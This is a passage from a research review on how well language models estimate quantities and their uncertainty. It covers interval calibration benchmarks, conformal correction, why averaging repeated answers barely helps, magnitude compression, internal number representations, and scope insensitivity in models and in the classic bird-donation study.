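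Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time it responds. The slice holds a fixed share β of the total probability, its position is random, and the model treats it as the whole distribution. If the full distribution is right, it follows that:

coverage = β × requested confidence

A β of 0.65 would give coverage of about 59% at 90% confidence, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage is fairly close to these figures, but also to a constant 62%. The FermiEval results therefore can't be used to distinguish this hypothesis from the simpler explanation that the model ignores the requested percentage.

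The results from Bahaj and colleagues are a better test, because under the hypothesis coverage at 95% should be about 1.6 times coverage at 60%. The ratio was 1.2 on the financial questions and at most 1 on the others. Under the hypothesis, coverage also shouldn't exceed the requested level, but GPT-4o-mini reached 69% on MMLU when asked for 60%. It could probably recall many of those answers, and any interval around a correct answer contains it. This could explain the high coverage, but not why coverage didn't rise with the requested confidence.

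If the hypothesis is right and each response uses a different random slice, repeated intervals should also fall in different places, and pooling enough of them should recover the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove this mathematically but left out experiments with repeated sampling because of the cost.

Bahaj and colleagues pooled intervals from GPT-4o-mini by taking three 95% intervals for the same question and keeping the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. On the medical questions, a single interval's coverage of 60.3% implies a β of 0.635, which leaves 0.365 of the probability outside each slice. Pooling three randomly placed slices would add half of that on average, for a coverage of about 79%, but the actual coverage was 71%. The same calculation gives 60% for the financial questions and 82% for MMLU, where the actual coverage was 36% and 76%.

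The repeated answers varied, but pooling them helped less than the hypothesis predicts. A simpler explanation fits these older models better, which is that they gave intervals of about the same width whatever percentage was requested, often around the wrong value. Nobody has tested the hypothesis properly on newer models.

### OpenEstimate

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and Andreas) asked models for full distributions instead of intervals. Its 178 questions concern statistics calculated from three databases: 43 from job adverts, 61 from company finance and 74 from a US health survey. One asks for the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. Most of the conditions that define these groups were chosen at random, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training and has to estimate them from related knowledge.

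The researchers tested six models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model chose a type of curve, such as a normal distribution, and set its centre and width. They then compared these curves with estimates based on a few random records from the database. As a rough guide to how accurate an estimate from five records can be, the average height of five randomly chosen men is typically within about 3 cm of the average for all men.

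The table shows how often the centre of o4-mini's distribution was closer to the truth than the estimate from the records.

| Subject | Against 5 records | Against 30 records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 74% | 38% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Job adverts | 37% | 9% |

Overall, Renda and colleagues found the models' distributions about as informative as five records, but this varied a lot by subject. The finance result probably reflects the data more than the model. A few huge deals can dominate an average, so even a sample of 30 companies may give a poor estimate.

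Results were less favourable on the continuous ranked probability score, which also takes the width of the distribution into account and for which lower is better. o4-mini's score was 1.17 times that of five records on health, 1.01 times on finance and 2.42 times on jobs. Combining its distributions with five records still gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time.

Whether the models were overconfident depended on the subject. If a normal distribution has the right width, about 80% of true values fall within 1.3 standard deviations of its centre. On finance, even the best models' distributions were so narrow that it took about three standard deviations to include 80%. On jobs, their distributions were too wide. On health, a narrower distribution was a good sign of a more accurate estimate, but it wasn't a reliable sign on the other subjects. Changing the prompt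 or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

### LifeEval

A wrong interval on a single Fermi question doesn't show what confidence would have been right. LifeEval, the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, avoids this problem, because life tables give the correct confidence for each guess:

correct confidence = Σ (chance of reaching each age × chance of dying at that age)

The sum covers all ages within the interval. Some of the 808 questions are much harder than others, and even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average.

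The 11 models were far too confident that their guesses were within one year of the right answer, as described earlier, but not confident enough that they were within 20 years. Their confidence in the 20-year range averaged 80.5%, when it should have been 92.0%. From the narrowest interval to the widest, their confidence rose by only 46 percentage points, when it should have risen by 82.

People also show this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Some of it may be a statistical artefact, because any noisy measure of confidence will tend to look too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. But the size of the effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and GPT-4o scored 0.60, while the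 five reasoning models averaged 0.17. The reasoning models' stated confidence also correlated at 0.94 with the correct confidence, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

Some models from 2025 could therefore judge uncertainty about lifespans well. But lifespans are an unusually favourable case, because the uncertainty comes from differences between people. Published tables describe these differences, and the models may have seen those tables in training. Much of the uncertainty in a Fermi problem comes from gaps in the model's own knowledge, which published tables don't describe.

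### Frontier models in 2026

Newer results partly supersede the older ones. In the forecasting benchmark by Qin and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their intervals when asked for 95% confidence instead of 80%, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew as the requested confidence rose. The models also tended to give wider intervals, relative to the true value, when their estimates were further off.

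Naming a confidence level in the prompt improves coverage. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when the prompt specified a 90% interval and 68% when it gave no percentage. More reasoning helped less consistently. Going from low to high effort raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1's stayed at about 77%.

Models did much worse in another test. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models for 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, each with a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, and more reasoning didn't improve this overall. The rate was about 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 20% for GPT-5.2. Opus's estimates were reasonable, with a median error of about 23%, so the main problem was that its intervals were too narrow.

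The wording may have contributed to the narrow intervals. An example question asks for a "95% confidence interval", a term that published surveys use for sampling error alone. If 40% of 1,000 respondents say yes, the survey's interval runs from about 37% to 43%. A model that copies this convention would give a narrow interval even if it had only a vague idea of the percentage. It would be clearer to ask for a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true figure, allowing for everything the model doesn't know.

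The most recent models also have trouble estimating uncertainty when they can calculate it from data. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave 12 AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, artificial datasets and tools for analysing them. Some tasks asked for the size of an effect, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion, with a 95% interval. On both of the study's exams, the intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow. On the harder exam, GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer but came fourth overall because its intervals were poor. The interval tasks test statistical skill more than a model's awareness of what it doesn't know.

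Models whose estimates are accurate on average can also give ranges that often miss the true value. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The estimates were well calibrated, with errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, but the individual models' plausible ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

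Newer models may therefore no longer ignore the requested confidence level entirely, but they still give overconfident intervals. FermiEval's 65% comes from small, older models, and none of the newer studies used Fermi questions, so the figure for a current frontier model could be quite different.

### People on similar tasks

People are not obviously better than models at this. Their 100% intervals often contain the answer only about 40% of the time, which is worse than the small models' 65% on FermiEval and similar to the best results from Hobor and colleagues. But the people and models answered different questions, and a fair comparison would give both the same ones.

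*ConfidenceBench* (2026) included one human tester, who was better calibrated than any of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. However, it measured confidence in answers, not intervals, and one tester's result is weak evidence about people in general.

People may also be better than models at learning from other answers. Bahaj and colleagues cite research showing that people's estimates improved after they saw other people's. But when GPT-4o-mini saw three of its own earlier intervals and proposed a new one, its coverage on the medical questions fell from 60% to 51%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because other people's estimates provide new information that the model's own earlier answers mostly lack.

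### Conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment, a method Epstein and colleagues used, can widen intervals that are too narrow by using questions with known answers.

1. Score each interval by how far the true value lies outside it. If the interval runs from 3 to 5 and the true exponent is 7, the score is 2. If the true exponent is 4, the score is −1, because the truth is inside the interval and 1 away from the nearest end.
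2. Sort the scores. Suppose they are −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. Five of the nine intervals contain the truth, which is 56% instead of 80%.
3. Add one to the number of questions, multiply by the desired confidence and round up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 2.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. An interval from 6 to 7 becomes 4 to 9.

This works because the score for a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine old scores, so the chance that it is no higher than the eighth-lowest old score is at least 80%. On FermiEval, the adjustment brought all the main models close to the requested coverage. It also improved their average Winkler scores by 25% at 90% confidence and 59% at 99%, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

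The position in step 3 exists only if there are at least nine questions with known answers for 90% confidence, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for their 95% intervals, fewer than the 19 the guarantee requires. The new questions must also resemble the old ones, so if the adjustment is based on Olympiad questions, the guarantee doesn't cover, say, estimates of the cost of a technology that doesn't exist yet. A new model or prompt requires a new adjustment.

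Even when the method works, it guarantees coverage only on average. The FermiEval version widens every interval by the same amount, including those for quantities the model already estimates accurately. Widening by a factor of 100 in each direction would turn a correct figure of 68 million for the population of France into a range from 680,000 to 6.8 billion.

Hobor and colleagues instead scaled the adjustment to the width of the model's interval, so answers the model marked as more uncertain got larger corrections. Coverage then came close to 95% in most groups. They describe the widening as two to five times, but their formula extends the interval by that many original widths on each side of the estimate, so the new intervals were about four to ten times as wide. This method works best if the model's intervals are wider where its errors are larger.

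### Token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues also tried to estimate the model's uncertainty without asking it for an interval. A language model writes text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the model must answer with only a power of ten, these probabilities form a distribution over the possible answers. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives 55% to an exponent of 4, 25% to 5, 12% to 3, 5% to 6 and 3% to 7. The three most likely exponents add up to 92%, so the 90% interval runs from 3 to 5. The 95% interval also includes 6.

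GPT-4o-mini's coverage with this method was 85% at 90% confidence, 89% at 95% and 90% at 99%. This is much better than the coverage of its stated intervals, but at 99% it still missed ten times as often as it should have. The intervals were also wider, and at 90% confidence the Winkler score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, though it improved at the two higher levels. The model may therefore have some information about its uncertainty that its stated intervals don't reflect.

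Unlike conformal adjustment, the basic method can produce an interval for any new question without using questions with known answers. However, it has no coverage guarantee, and it needs token probabilities. Of the three main models, only GPT-4o-mini provided enough of them. The method may also fail if a model reasons before it answers, because the answer often appears in the reasoning, which makes the final token almost certain. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem. In their tests, token probabilities were usually higher than stated confidence and slightly less well calibrated.

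Token probabilities also don't always correspond to beliefs about the world. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) gave GPT-4o a sentence about drawing a marble at random from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The model put 99.7% of its probability on the word "red", although the chance of drawing a red marble was about 50.3%. A model could likewise put nearly all its probability on one power of ten because that power is slightly more likely than the next.

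*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) showed that a small trained program can use a model's internal activity to accurately predict the spread of its possible answers. But the paper checked the resulting intervals against the model's own answers, not the true values. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would have almost no spread, so narrow intervals don't show that the answers are correct.

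The forecasting system in *LEAP* (2026) takes a central estimate from the model but, instead of asking the model how uncertain it is, sets the width of the interval from a fixed table, based on the kind of evidence behind the estimate. When past data provide a reliable starting point, the system also discards estimates more than four standard deviations from it, treating them as probable mistakes, such as a wrong unit. This method can be used on new questions without token probabilities, but the intervals are only as good as the widths its designers chose for the table.

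## Where quantity errors come from and whether averaging removes them

A user who distrusts a single estimate can ask the model the same question thirty times and average the answers. Averaging people's guesses often works well. The statistician Francis Galton studied a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their median was within 0.8% of the true weight (Fortuna and Bertalanič, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, 2026). Averaging lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but it doesn't remove an error that every guess shares.

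Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to 529 realFP questions from 15 open-weight models to find out how much of the error is shared. The models have 3 to 72 billion parameters, and most answered each question about 350 times. Depending on the model, 12–34% of answers were within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3) of the answer key, and 30–63% were off by more than a factor of 100.

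### Shared and random error

The study splits the order-of-magnitude error of each answer into three parts:

error = overall bias + item-level error + residual

The overall bias is the model's average error over all questions. The item-level error is the difference between its average error on one question and that bias, and the residual is the part of the error that varies between answers to the same question.

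Suppose the true value is 1,000, and a model with an overall bias of 0.3 answers 20,000, 40,000 and 50,000. On a log10 scale, the errors are 1.30, 1.60 and 1.70, which average 1.53. Subtracting the overall bias leaves an item-level error of about 1.23. Averaging the logarithms of the answers gives a combined estimate of about 34,000. If these three answers are typical of the model, averaging a thousand more would give much the same result.

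To measure how much of the error is shared, the study compares two variances. A is the variance of the item-level error across questions, and B is the average variance of the residuals:

ρ = A / (A + B)

For the median model, ρ was 0.906. The effective number of independent answers in a team of N is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For thirty answers, the effective number is 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30 / 27.3, or about 1.1. Adding more answers hardly helps, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.1.

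Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the answers to each question had been just as far from the truth but equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%. For a given question and run, the residuals of two answers were almost uncorrelated, so the answers varied independently around the wrong value.

The 1.7% reduction is in absolute error, with any error above five orders of magnitude counted as five, whereas the 9% reduction implied by an effective number of 1.1 is in squared error. Averaging reduces absolute error only if some answers are too high and others too low. If all thirty are too low, their average has the same absolute error as the individual answers have on average.

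Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the past share prices of an unnamed online retailer (Amazon) and asked it thirty times to estimate the average price for 2024. The true figure was $184.63, and Claude's median answer was $145. Averaging the answers did not reduce the error. The individual answers were off by 22.55% on average, and their average was also off by 22.55%.

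Agreement between repeated answers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In the realFP study, the middle half of a team's five answers typically spanned a factor of 1.6, while single answers were off by a median factor of 72.

In their earlier study of 13 models, Fortuna and Bertalanič found a somewhat larger benefit: averaging reduced the error by about 6%. A single answer was within a factor of ten of the truth on 32% of questions, and the average of a team's thirty answers was that close on only 33%. At least one of the thirty was that close on 57%, so picking out the best answer would help a great deal if anyone knew how to recognize it. Some of those good answers were probably luck, because thirty widely spread guesses will often include one near the truth.

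### Magnitude compression

All 15 models generally overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, a pattern called magnitude compression.

For each model, Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line to the errors. The slopes ranged from −0.21 to −0.48, with a median of −0.37, and the median crossing point, where the line predicts no error, was about 2 million (10^6.3). A model with these median values would have the following errors:

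expected error = −0.37 × (log₁₀(true value) − 6.3)

For a true value of 1,000, the expected error is about +1.2 orders of magnitude, which is too high by a factor of about 17. For a true value of a billion, it is −1.0, which is too low by a factor of 10. The true value at which the expected error is zero is between about 300,000 and 25 million for 11 of the models, but it is 10¹⁶ for Mistral 7B, whose errors fit a straight line poorly.

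Compression explains a median of only 17% of the variance in per-question error. Most of the shared error is specific to the question, so a model may greatly overestimate one quantity and underestimate another of the same size.

Compression may come from ignorance about the quantity, even in a model that handles numbers well. Someone who knows little about a quantity does best to guess near a typical answer, which will be too high if the quantity is small and too low if it is large. People's judgments of magnitude also drift towards the middle of the range. If ignorance is the cause, compression should fade as models become more accurate. The two most accurate models on the Science Olympiad questions, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6 27B, fit this prediction. Their slopes there were −0.06 and 0.00, compared with −0.25 and −0.22 on realFP, where both were less accurate.

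Errors in the answer key can produce the same pattern. If the key is a hundred times too high, a correct answer looks like an underestimate of a large quantity. Such errors may account for part of the compression on realFP.

It might seem that users could undo compression by stretching a model's estimates away from 2 million. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested a correction of this general form, fitted to questions with known answers:

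corrected log₁₀ estimate = a + b × log₁₀ estimate

The best-fitting b was below 1, which pulls estimates closer together, whereas stretching them would require b above 1. This is because many of a model's very large estimates are overestimates, so when it answers "a trillion", the true value tends to be smaller. The user knows the estimate but not the true value, so they can't tell which answers compression has made too small.

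The correction reduced the error of single answers by a median of 2.7%, and at most 11.8%, on questions not used to fit it. The reduction came from removing the overall bias, and the item-level error was almost unchanged.

### Number lines inside models

Magnitude compression may also come from how models represent numbers internally. A model converts each piece of text into a long list of values, and researchers can check how the lists for different numbers are arranged. On a logarithmic number line, 100 is as far from 1,000 as 1,000 is from 10,000.

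AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for such a line in six small models. They fed in numbers near successive powers of ten and found the direction along which the internal values varied most. In Mistral 7B, the spacing of the numbers along this direction was close to logarithmic. In Llama 2 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 Large, the steps between powers of ten became shorter as the numbers grew, while in Llama 3.2 1B they became longer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were only loosely in order. The compression was weaker in all six models when the researchers used a method that accounts for the numbers' true values.

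Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found more consistent results. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B arranged numbers, durations and distances roughly logarithmically in every layer of the second half of the network. Cacioli suggests that the training text may be responsible. In 500,000 web documents, a number ten times as large appeared about a sixth as often, and a system that represents common values more precisely than rare ones would have a roughly logarithmic scale. Cacioli acknowledges that this evidence is correlational, because the study didn't train models on text with a different mix of numbers.

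Even if the explanation is right, a logarithmic number line wouldn't cause magnitude compression. An error of a given length on such a line changes a number by the same factor whether the number is large or small, so it wouldn't lead a model to overestimate thousands and underestimate billions. A line on which the steps between powers of ten keep getting shorter might do so, but only three of the six models in the study by AlQuabeh and colleagues clearly had one.

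It is also unclear how much models use these number lines. Cacioli's two main models did no better than chance at choosing the longer of two durations or distances, although both had orderly number lines for them. (The questions mixed units such as days and years, so the models may have failed at converting units instead.)

Cacioli also tested cause and effect by changing Llama's internal values along the direction that tracks a number's size. In an early layer, this affected the model's comparisons of numbers about four times as much as a change along a random direction did. In the later layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random change. The pattern therefore seems to contribute little to comparisons in the layer where it is clearest, although the test could have missed more complicated ways the model might use it.

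Models also have to treat digits as text. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) points out that a sequence such as 911 can be a quantity or a string of characters, depending on the context. These studies all concern numbers that the model reads or recalls. In a Fermi problem, the model has to estimate a number that it can't read or recall, such as how much concrete the world produces, and even a perfect internal number line wouldn't supply that figure.

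### Missing facts, wrong factors and arithmetic

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.60–0.69, even after removing the effect of compression. Models from the same family had errors hardly more alike than those of other models, so the causes must be common to many models, such as similar training text or ambiguous questions. Known errors in the answer key explain little of the similarity, because leaving out the suspect questions reduced the shared error by only about 5%.

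Arithmetic is the easiest cause to test, because a program can do the multiplication. Fortuna and Bertalanič had five models list the factors of each estimate and leave the multiplication to a calculator. This increased the error of three-answer teams by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Adding a list of reference values, such as the world population and the density of steel, increased the error by another 0.28 orders of magnitude. They conclude that the models chose the wrong factors, and that multiplying several bad factors can produce a larger error than a single bad guess.

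But the two prompts also differed in how the models had to reach an answer. The ordinary prompt asked for the final number before the reasoning, so most of the models were probably guessing the answer directly. The calculator prompt made them start with a list of factors, which they could only multiply or divide. The result therefore shows that a calculator can't make up for badly chosen factors, but not how often models make arithmetic mistakes when they work through an estimate before answering. If such mistakes were a major source of error, accuracy should fall as calculations get longer, but Sentinel's frontier model did about as well on questions with five or more steps as on those with one or two.

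The evidence that missing facts matter is stronger. The calculator experiment used the same reference list for every question, so the list often wouldn't have contained what the model needed. When Rahgouy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the annotators' facts for each question, its fp-score tripled. Its average error was still about a factor of ten, and adding irrelevant facts made its answers worse, so GPT-4 also had trouble choosing the right facts and combining them.

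The wording of a prompt can affect which factors a model chooses. During their study, Fortuna and Bertalanič changed their prompt to instruct models to break the quantity into a short chain of factors and keep track of units. In the six models tested with both prompts, the new one reduced the average error by about 8%, several times the median gain from averaging thirty answers.

They also gave the members of five-model teams different methods, such as starting from a similar known quantity or setting lower and upper bounds. This reduced team error by 4.6% and the variance of item-level error by 10%, but the reduction in team error wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.089).

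For GPT-4, missing facts seem to have been the largest problem, followed by choosing and combining factors, with arithmetic a minor problem. This ranking is tentative because no study has compared all three causes in the same model.

### Debate and mixed teams

Debate, which might expose mistakes that averaging can't remove, hardly changed the item-level error in a test by Fortuna and Bertalanič. Teams of five copies of the same model answered each question, then revised their answers twice after seeing those of their teammates. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same final number on half or more of the questions. Averaging and debate together reduced the error by 2.1% compared with a single answer, but required 15 answers per question.

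Most of the small gain from debate seems to come from the chance to revise, since models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much. Because of a bug, 22.5% of the teams saw a misread number from a teammate, but excluding those teams gave similar results.

Making a model's answers more varied doesn't help much either. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is. In four models, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the average error of groups of ten answers by less than 1%.

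Combining answers from different models works better than combining answers from one model. The errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty such answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.1 when all thirty come from the same model. A mixed team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average of the five single-model teams, but it wasn't significantly better than the team made up only of its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried all 4,928 combinations of two to five of the 15 models, and none was significantly better than a team of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model.

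In their earlier study, a team of five different models with 7–8 billion parameters outperformed its members. Mixing may therefore help most when no model is clearly better than the rest. Metaculus's large bot teams likewise did worse than small teams of the best bots. But mixing these 15 models can't remove magnitude compression, because they all tend to err in the same direction as each other, both on small quantities and on very large ones.

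### Tests in which averaging helped

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Probing LLM World Models*. They asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fit in a measuring cup, and checked the answers by filling the containers themselves. They compared the median of thirty answers with a single answer at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely next word. The table shows the average error for five of the models, as a multiple of the true value.

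| Model | Single answer | Median of thirty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 1,593 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The weaker models improved enormously, but GPT-4 Turbo barely did. Much of the difference from the realFP results comes from how the two studies measure error. On this study's measure, an estimate 1,000 times too high has an error of 999, while one 1,000 times too low has an error of only 0.999. A few extremely high answers can therefore dominate a model's average, and taking the median removes them. On a logarithmic scale, both mistakes count as three orders of magnitude, so the gain would be much smaller. The measure also penalizes underestimates very little, so answering "one" to every question would give an average error just below 1, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's.

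The two studies also collected answers differently. Chuang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and told models to think step by step, which probably made the answers more varied. Fortuna and Bertalanič put the same 15 container questions to 14 of the models from their own study. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 2.1%, but by 21.7% for gpt-oss-20b. That model's ρ was only 0.194 on these questions, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones. Averaging can therefore work well when a model's answers vary a lot and fall on both sides of the truth.

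Chuang and colleagues also asked for figures from 2024, including Ford's sales and Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state. The median was again at least as good as the other methods they tried. Its advantage was less consistent when they asked about the 2025 German election.

### Frontier models, reasoning and search

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no closed frontier models, turned off extended reasoning and gave the models no search tools. Brenne and Meske partly fill this gap by testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and letting them reason before answering. Their test includes five Fermi questions from Kalyan and colleagues' data. The table shows the median of thirty answers from each model.

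| Quantity | Answer key | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average yearly income worldwide | $11,428 | $14,000 | $14,200 | $12,000 |
| Cost of rebuilding the New York subway | $450 billion | $900 billion | $1,050 billion | $278 billion |
| Restaurant spending per person | $2,796 | $3,250 | $2,825 | $2,100 |
| Petrol a car uses in its lifetime (litres) | 19,200 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 37,500 |
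| Units of blood donated per day | 40,700 | 34,500 | 40,000 | 75,000 |

Every median is within a factor of 2.4 of the answer key, much closer than in Sentinel's run, where the median error was a factor of six. But five questions are too few to show that these models are generally this accurate, and the answers had been online since 2021. The models may also have searched for the answers, since they ran in the companies' web interfaces, where some had looked up the answers to easier trial questions.

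Averaging also helped more than it did with the smaller models. Across the five questions, it reduced the average percentage error by about 13% for GPT-5 and Gemini and 9% for Claude. Combining all three models' answers gave an average error of 30%, compared with 40% for GPT-5, the best single model. That advantage depends entirely on the subway question, where Claude's answers were mostly too low and the others' mostly too high. On the other four questions, the combined answers had an average error of 19%, about the same as GPT-5's, while Gemini's was 10%.

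Reasoning before answering may also reduce the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič reported in their earlier study that gpt-oss-20b reasons first even when the prompt asks for the answer first. In the larger study, its median error on realFP was a factor of about 9, compared with 12 for Qwen2.5 72B, which has more than three times as many parameters. But the models differ in many other ways, including training. A better test would run the same model with and without extended reasoning and compare its errors on each item.

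The effect of search on item-level error is also unknown. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest looking up a reference value for each factor, but they haven't tested this. A model that repeatedly confuses the figure for cement with the one for concrete will get the Grand Canyon question wrong however many times a user asks. A single search could correct all its answers, but search could also introduce a shared error if every run finds the same wrong page.

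## Whether model judgments respond to the size of what is at stake

An accurate estimate helps with a decision only if the person or model making the decision uses it. People often offer to pay about as much to prevent a small harm as to prevent one a hundred times larger. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, and researchers have also looked for it in language models.

### The bird study

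In the best-known example, researchers asked three groups of people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds were at risk each year, another read 20,000 and the last read 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, which works out to 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than 0.05 cents a bird in the last.

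Nobody saw more than one of the numbers. This between-group design stops people from adjusting their answers to look consistent, but it also leaves them with nothing to compare their number with. The design also means no individual in the study gave contradictory answers.

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the experiment, which the researchers ran for Exxon after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Exxon expected public officials to use a similar survey to price the damage, so it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company had no influence on the topics or methods. The three numbers of bird deaths in the experiment roughly matched the range in real spills.

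### Why people give similar answers

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people judge a large group by picturing a typical member. A person asked how much they would pay to save birds from oil ponds might imagine one exhausted bird covered in oil and turn their feeling about it into a dollar amount. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the amount hardly changes.

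In one study, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum judged a selection of 37 public issues, such as the threat pollution poses to peregrine falcons. Each visitor answered on only one scale: dollars, political support, importance, or the satisfaction they would get from donating. The ranking of the issues by dollars correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 with the other three rankings, which suggests that one underlying attitude drives all four answers. But people who took numbers into account on every scale would also produce similar rankings, so the result doesn't show that people ignore numbers.

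*Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) reports that people who value something by feeling distinguish between nothing and something but hardly between different amounts, while people who value it by calculation respond more steadily to the amount.

Another explanation is that donors pay for the "warm glow" of having done something good, and $80 may be enough for that regardless of the number of birds. A commenter in the online discussion *scope insensitivity* notes that experiments can't easily separate this explanation from the one that people base their judgment on a typical member of the group. According to the same discussion, the effect shrinks but doesn't disappear when people's own profits are at stake.

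### Whether it is an error

Some economists attribute such results to poor survey technique, or to people's limited incomes and the other things they could buy. Offers can't keep rising in proportion to the number of birds, because at 4 cents a bird, someone would have to pay $8,000 for 200,000 birds and $8 million for 200 million. No price for a bird is obviously correct, so none of the three average offers is wrong by itself.

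But limited income is a poor explanation for these offers, because a person who can afford $88 for 200,000 birds could have offered $10 for 2,000. A better defence is that people took the question as a request for a reasonable donation to a good cause and answered sensibly. In that case the answers are fine as donations, but a court can't use them to judge how much worse one spill was than another.

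### What a correct response would be

In discussions of language models, "scope insensitivity" can refer to three different problems.

A valuation that ignores the number affected is the closest parallel to the bird study. A plan that saves everyone another plan saves, plus others, should be worth at least as much. How much more it should be worth depends on who is deciding. A health ministry should normally value saving 20,000 lives about ten times as much as saving 2,000, but a household's donation doesn't have to rise tenfold.

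A model may also give a probability that barely moves when the threshold or deadline changes. Suppose a dam has a 2% chance of failing in any year that it is still standing. Then:

chance of failure within T years = 1 − 0.98ᵀ

If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, independent of other years, its chance of happening at least once is 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. A model that answers 15% for one, ten and fifty years is therefore badly wrong about the first and last. The probability of exceeding a higher threshold can never be larger than the probability of exceeding a lower one, but how quickly it should fall as the threshold rises depends on the evidence. If a city certainly has between one and two million people, the chance that it has more than 1,000 is 100%, and so is the chance that it has more than 100,000.

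A model may give intervals that don't widen when the user asks for more confidence, as GPT-4o-mini's flat coverage on FermiEval suggests. If the model's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, its 99% interval should be 1.57 times as wide as its 90% interval.

### Spending and donations

An early, informal test asked GPT-3.5 Turbo what share of revenue a company might reasonably spend to solve a problem that made each affected employee lose one day of work a week. The answer stopped changing once the problem affected more than 25% of the workforce. It was also nearly the same when the affected employees couldn't work at all, which is about five times the loss. Letting the model reason didn't fix this insensitivity, but asking all the questions in the same chat did. The result is mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

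Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model decided how much of a $5 budget to donate to the victims of a humanitarian crisis. As the number of victims rose from one to 3 million, the average donation fell from $3.29 to $2.38. In another experiment, a single victim described in detail received $3.60 and a group of eight described in the same detail received $3.59.

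A rational donor would not necessarily give more as the number of victims rises, contrary to Raiyan's argument, because $5 buys the same amount of food whether one person is hungry or 3 million are. The budget also left little room for donations to grow, since the maximum was only about 1.5 times the average for one victim. The fall in donations as the number of victims rose is harder to defend, but that number explained only about 6% of the variation and had no effect on some models' donations.

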